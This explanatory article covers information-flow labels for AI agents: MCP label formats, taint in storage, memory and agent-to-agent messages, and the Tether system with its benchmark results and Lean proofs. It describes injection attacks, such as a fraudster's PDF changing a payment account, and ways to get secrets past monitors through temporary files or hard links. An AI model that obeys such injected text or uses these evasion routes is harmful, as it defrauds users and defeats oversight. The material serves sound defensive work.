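A server that relies on the labels in the published examples has to trust the client too, because those labels are unsigned. The labels may also reveal information to the server. In the Teams example, the list of permitted readers contains their user IDs, which an outside server doesn't need. GitHub's single word "private" reveals less.

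A gateway can label an old server's results, but the client has to carry those labels into later calls. If it doesn't, the gateway can't determine from the next call whether the account number came from the clerk or the PDF. The gateway could search its earlier results for the number, or treat the call as tainted by everything it has returned to that client. Tools that run inside the client, such as a command shell, may bypass the gateway.

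### Product support in late 2026

Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, have released four pieces of this system:

| Product | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Returns one label per result if the client sends the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` | Doesn't enforce the labels |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent | With `FIDES_IFC=true`, keeps a context label, attaches it to calls and checks built-in policies | Experimental; covers selected GitHub tools and no other servers |
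| Agent Framework security module | Labels content, hides untrusted results and checks calls | Experimental; Python only |
| Open-source gateway | Adds labels and policies for existing servers, and evaluates Rego policies for clients | Covers selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers; developers must add others by hand |

Copilot CLI labels each call as a whole, like the basic planner, although the wire format can carry finer labels.

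GitHub's labelling code has also been changing quickly. According to pkg.go.dev, version 1.0.4, published on 11 May 2026, defined "public" as its only named confidentiality value. Version 1.0.5 added functions for the "private" marker. In May, the server put its label under the key `ifc`, while Microsoft's June example uses `com.github.ifc/labels`, so a client that checked only one key could miss the label. The server also omits the label if it can't determine whether a repository is private. A client should therefore treat a missing label as the most restrictive label.

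Microsoft's Agent Framework module gives unlabelled tool output the default label (untrusted, public). The documentation describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because "public" is the most permissive confidentiality label. If a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, the module would treat salaries as public and could let the agent post them. Developers can change the default, and a company with confidential data should.

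A developer can also declare that a tool's output is trusted, which replaces the label calculated from the inputs. A supplier lookup declared as trusted would therefore return a trusted record even if the supplier's name came from the fraudster's email. The formal model by Costa and colleagues taints the result in this case.

For tools that take actions, the module has two main settings. `accepts_untrusted: False` blocks a tool when the context is untrusted, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` limits how confidential the context may be. Both settings apply to the context label, so developers can't use them to require a trusted account number for a payment while allowing an untrusted reference. Developers can first run the module with enforcement off, so that it keeps the labels but blocks nothing, to see how often the policy would interfere with normal work.

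### The protocol proposal and other vendors

The Model Context Protocol doesn't yet include these labels. Its maintainers recommend `_meta` for testing an idea, or for a company that runs both the client and the server, but note that off-the-shelf clients won't read keys they don't recognize. In March 2026 they listed five open proposals for new annotations. The closest to a label format is SEP-1913, a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Under its rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and the record of sources accumulates, much as in a context label.

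An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is discussing the proposals. Under its Model Context Protocol charter, the group can recommend changes but not adopt them. SEP-1913 was still a draft in July, but a pull request by the developer kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, contains an early Python library for it. Servers could use the library to declare, for example, that data is medical or financial and where it may go. Microsoft plans to work with the protocol's community on a separate proposal for labels and policies.

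Even if an annotation is adopted, it might not be enough for payments. The maintainers distinguish hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true. They want contracts enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. A label used to approve a payment is a contract, so the company would still have to decide which servers' labels to trust.

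AWS has focused on call history instead. Its Dogwood engine, released in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules about past tool calls, and its Strands Box applies them inside a sandbox. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither keeps labels on files or other resources. A policy has to reconstruct each flow from the log, over a fixed number of steps, so an agent that copies a secret through enough temporary files could get past the policy.

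### Files, databases and long-term memory

Labels are easiest to lose in storage. Suppose a developer asks an agent to collect a public repository's open bug reports in a file in a private repository. GitHub's server labels the reports untrusted but labels files in private repositories trusted. When the agent later reads the file, the server therefore labels everything in it trusted, including any instruction that an attacker planted in a report. The server bases the label on the repository and has no record of where the file's contents came from.

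A policy can prevent this without any change to the storage. Let ℓ(v) be the label of the value v, and let r(s) be the label that anything read from the store s will get. The agent may write v to s only if

ℓ(v) ⊑ r(s)

An untrusted report may then go into an issue tracker, which is already untrusted, but not into the private repository unless someone endorses it. For confidentiality, the same rule stops the agent from saving a secret where others will read it as public. The drawback is that the agent can't save a plain summary of outside emails in any trusted store.

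The alternative is to store the label with the value. In a supplier database, each field would need a label, and every query would have to join the labels of the rows it combines. One untrusted invoice would make the total owed to Norden Paper untrusted, which may be correct but would probably annoy the clerk.

Long-term memory has the same problem, but it is harder to see. After reading the fraudster's PDF, the agent might save a note that Norden Paper has a new account number. A week later, its program inserts the note at the start of a new conversation, before the agent has read any email. The note should still carry the context label from the conversation in which the agent wrote it. The Agent Framework treats content without a label as trusted unless it is tool output, so if a memory component inserted the note without a label, the framework would presumably treat the fraudster's number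 as trusted.

*ContextNest* (2026) describes a store that records which documents informed an agent's work, who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since. An integrity label could take its list of writers from the recorded names. The check for alterations is less useful here because it wouldn't detect an invoice that was forged before it arrived.

### Messages between agents

An agent that passes work to another agent usually sends text, and the receiving program may treat that text as its user's request. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and another makes payments. The email agent opens a supplier's PDF and writes to the payment agent, "Pay Norden Paper 8,200 euros at its new account", followed by the account number. If the payment agent's program labels every incoming request as trusted, the account number loses its taint.

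The receiving program should start with the label on the message. If one agent calls the other as an MCP tool, `_meta` can carry that label. Sending the account number as a separate argument also helps. In a single paragraph of text, the payee and account number would share one label, so the payee that the clerk named would become untrusted along with the account number from the PDF.

Labels from another company need more caution, because "trusted" there may mean only that an employee forwarded the email. A cautious receiver could combine the claimed label with its own label for the sender:

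ℓ(received) = ℓ(claimed) ⊔ ℓ(sender)

If the receiver considers the sending agent untrusted, the message is untrusted regardless of its label. When labels are lists of writers, the join adds the sender to the list, so the sender can't hide that it contributed to the value.

Confidentiality depends on what the receiver does with the data. An agent that ignores labels may pass a secret on to anyone it deals with, so the sender's policy should treat a message to such an agent like an email to an outsider.

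### How Tether follows data through files

In an ordinary tool call, the server's developers know what the tool reads and writes. But an agent with a command shell can run any program, and a line such as `python report.py` doesn't reveal which files the script will open. Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, finds out by running the command and recording its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system:

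1. Tether runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds any outgoing network requests at a proxy.
2. It translates the recorded system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, write, copy and upload.
3. A policy engine checks the actions against the labels on the files and on the agent's context.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

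Let T be the context label and σ(f) the label of file f. The main rules are:

- when the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f);
- when the agent writes to f from its context, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T;
- when a command copies f to g, g takes the label σ(f), joined with the label of g's folder, and T stays the same.

The rule for copying avoids some label creep, because a command can move a secret file without the model reading it. In one example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and a status report is public:

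| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny |

Both uploads use identical commands, so checking the command text couldn't distinguish them. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of temporary files.

System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. So if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having flowed between them. This is sometimes too strict. For example, running `grep` on every file on the machine counts as reading all the secrets, even if the search finds nothing.

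### Tether's results and its machine-checked proof

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They used the same policy rules for every task but tailored the file labels and permitted hosts to each one. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's automatic classifier, Auto Mode, with and without the text of Tether's policy.

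| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 percent on LinuxArena. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, 17 from reading secret or sensitive files, for example with `grep`, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts.

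Tether got its perfect score on attacks in a test that included only runs in which it could model every action, which favours it over Auto Mode. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so a company with a new policy should expect more false alarms at first.

By their count, 28.2 percent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena require a monitor that can judge content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. A further 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can block these, but it can't yet track data through them.

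The policy engine is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine and that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading untrusted data. For a policy Π, a starting state S₀ and a definition of a bad state, each proof has roughly this form:

for every finite sequence of actions a, the state after running a from S₀ under Π is not bad

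A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because Lean checks every step. They cover runs of any length, including ones nobody has tested.

But the proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the step that infers those actions from system calls. If Tether misses a copy, the secret can get out even though the theorem holds for the actions Tether recorded. Sistla and colleagues found such gaps when they had a language model attack the system on ten tasks. One involved hard links, which give one file two names. Over three versions of Tether, the attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero. The proofs also take the starting labels as given, so they don't protect a secret file that somebody labelled public.

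*Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks processes and files with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. It attaches its marker to the underlying file instead of its name, so the marker remains when the file is renamed. Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF as a faster replacement for their own tracer and as a way to follow background processes.

Neither method would carry a label into the supplier database. If a script extracted the account number from the fraudster's PDF into a text file, Tether would label that file and any copies untrusted. But if another script then inserted the number into Norden Paper's record, the label would be lost. To prevent this, the company would have to block that write or store the label in the database.
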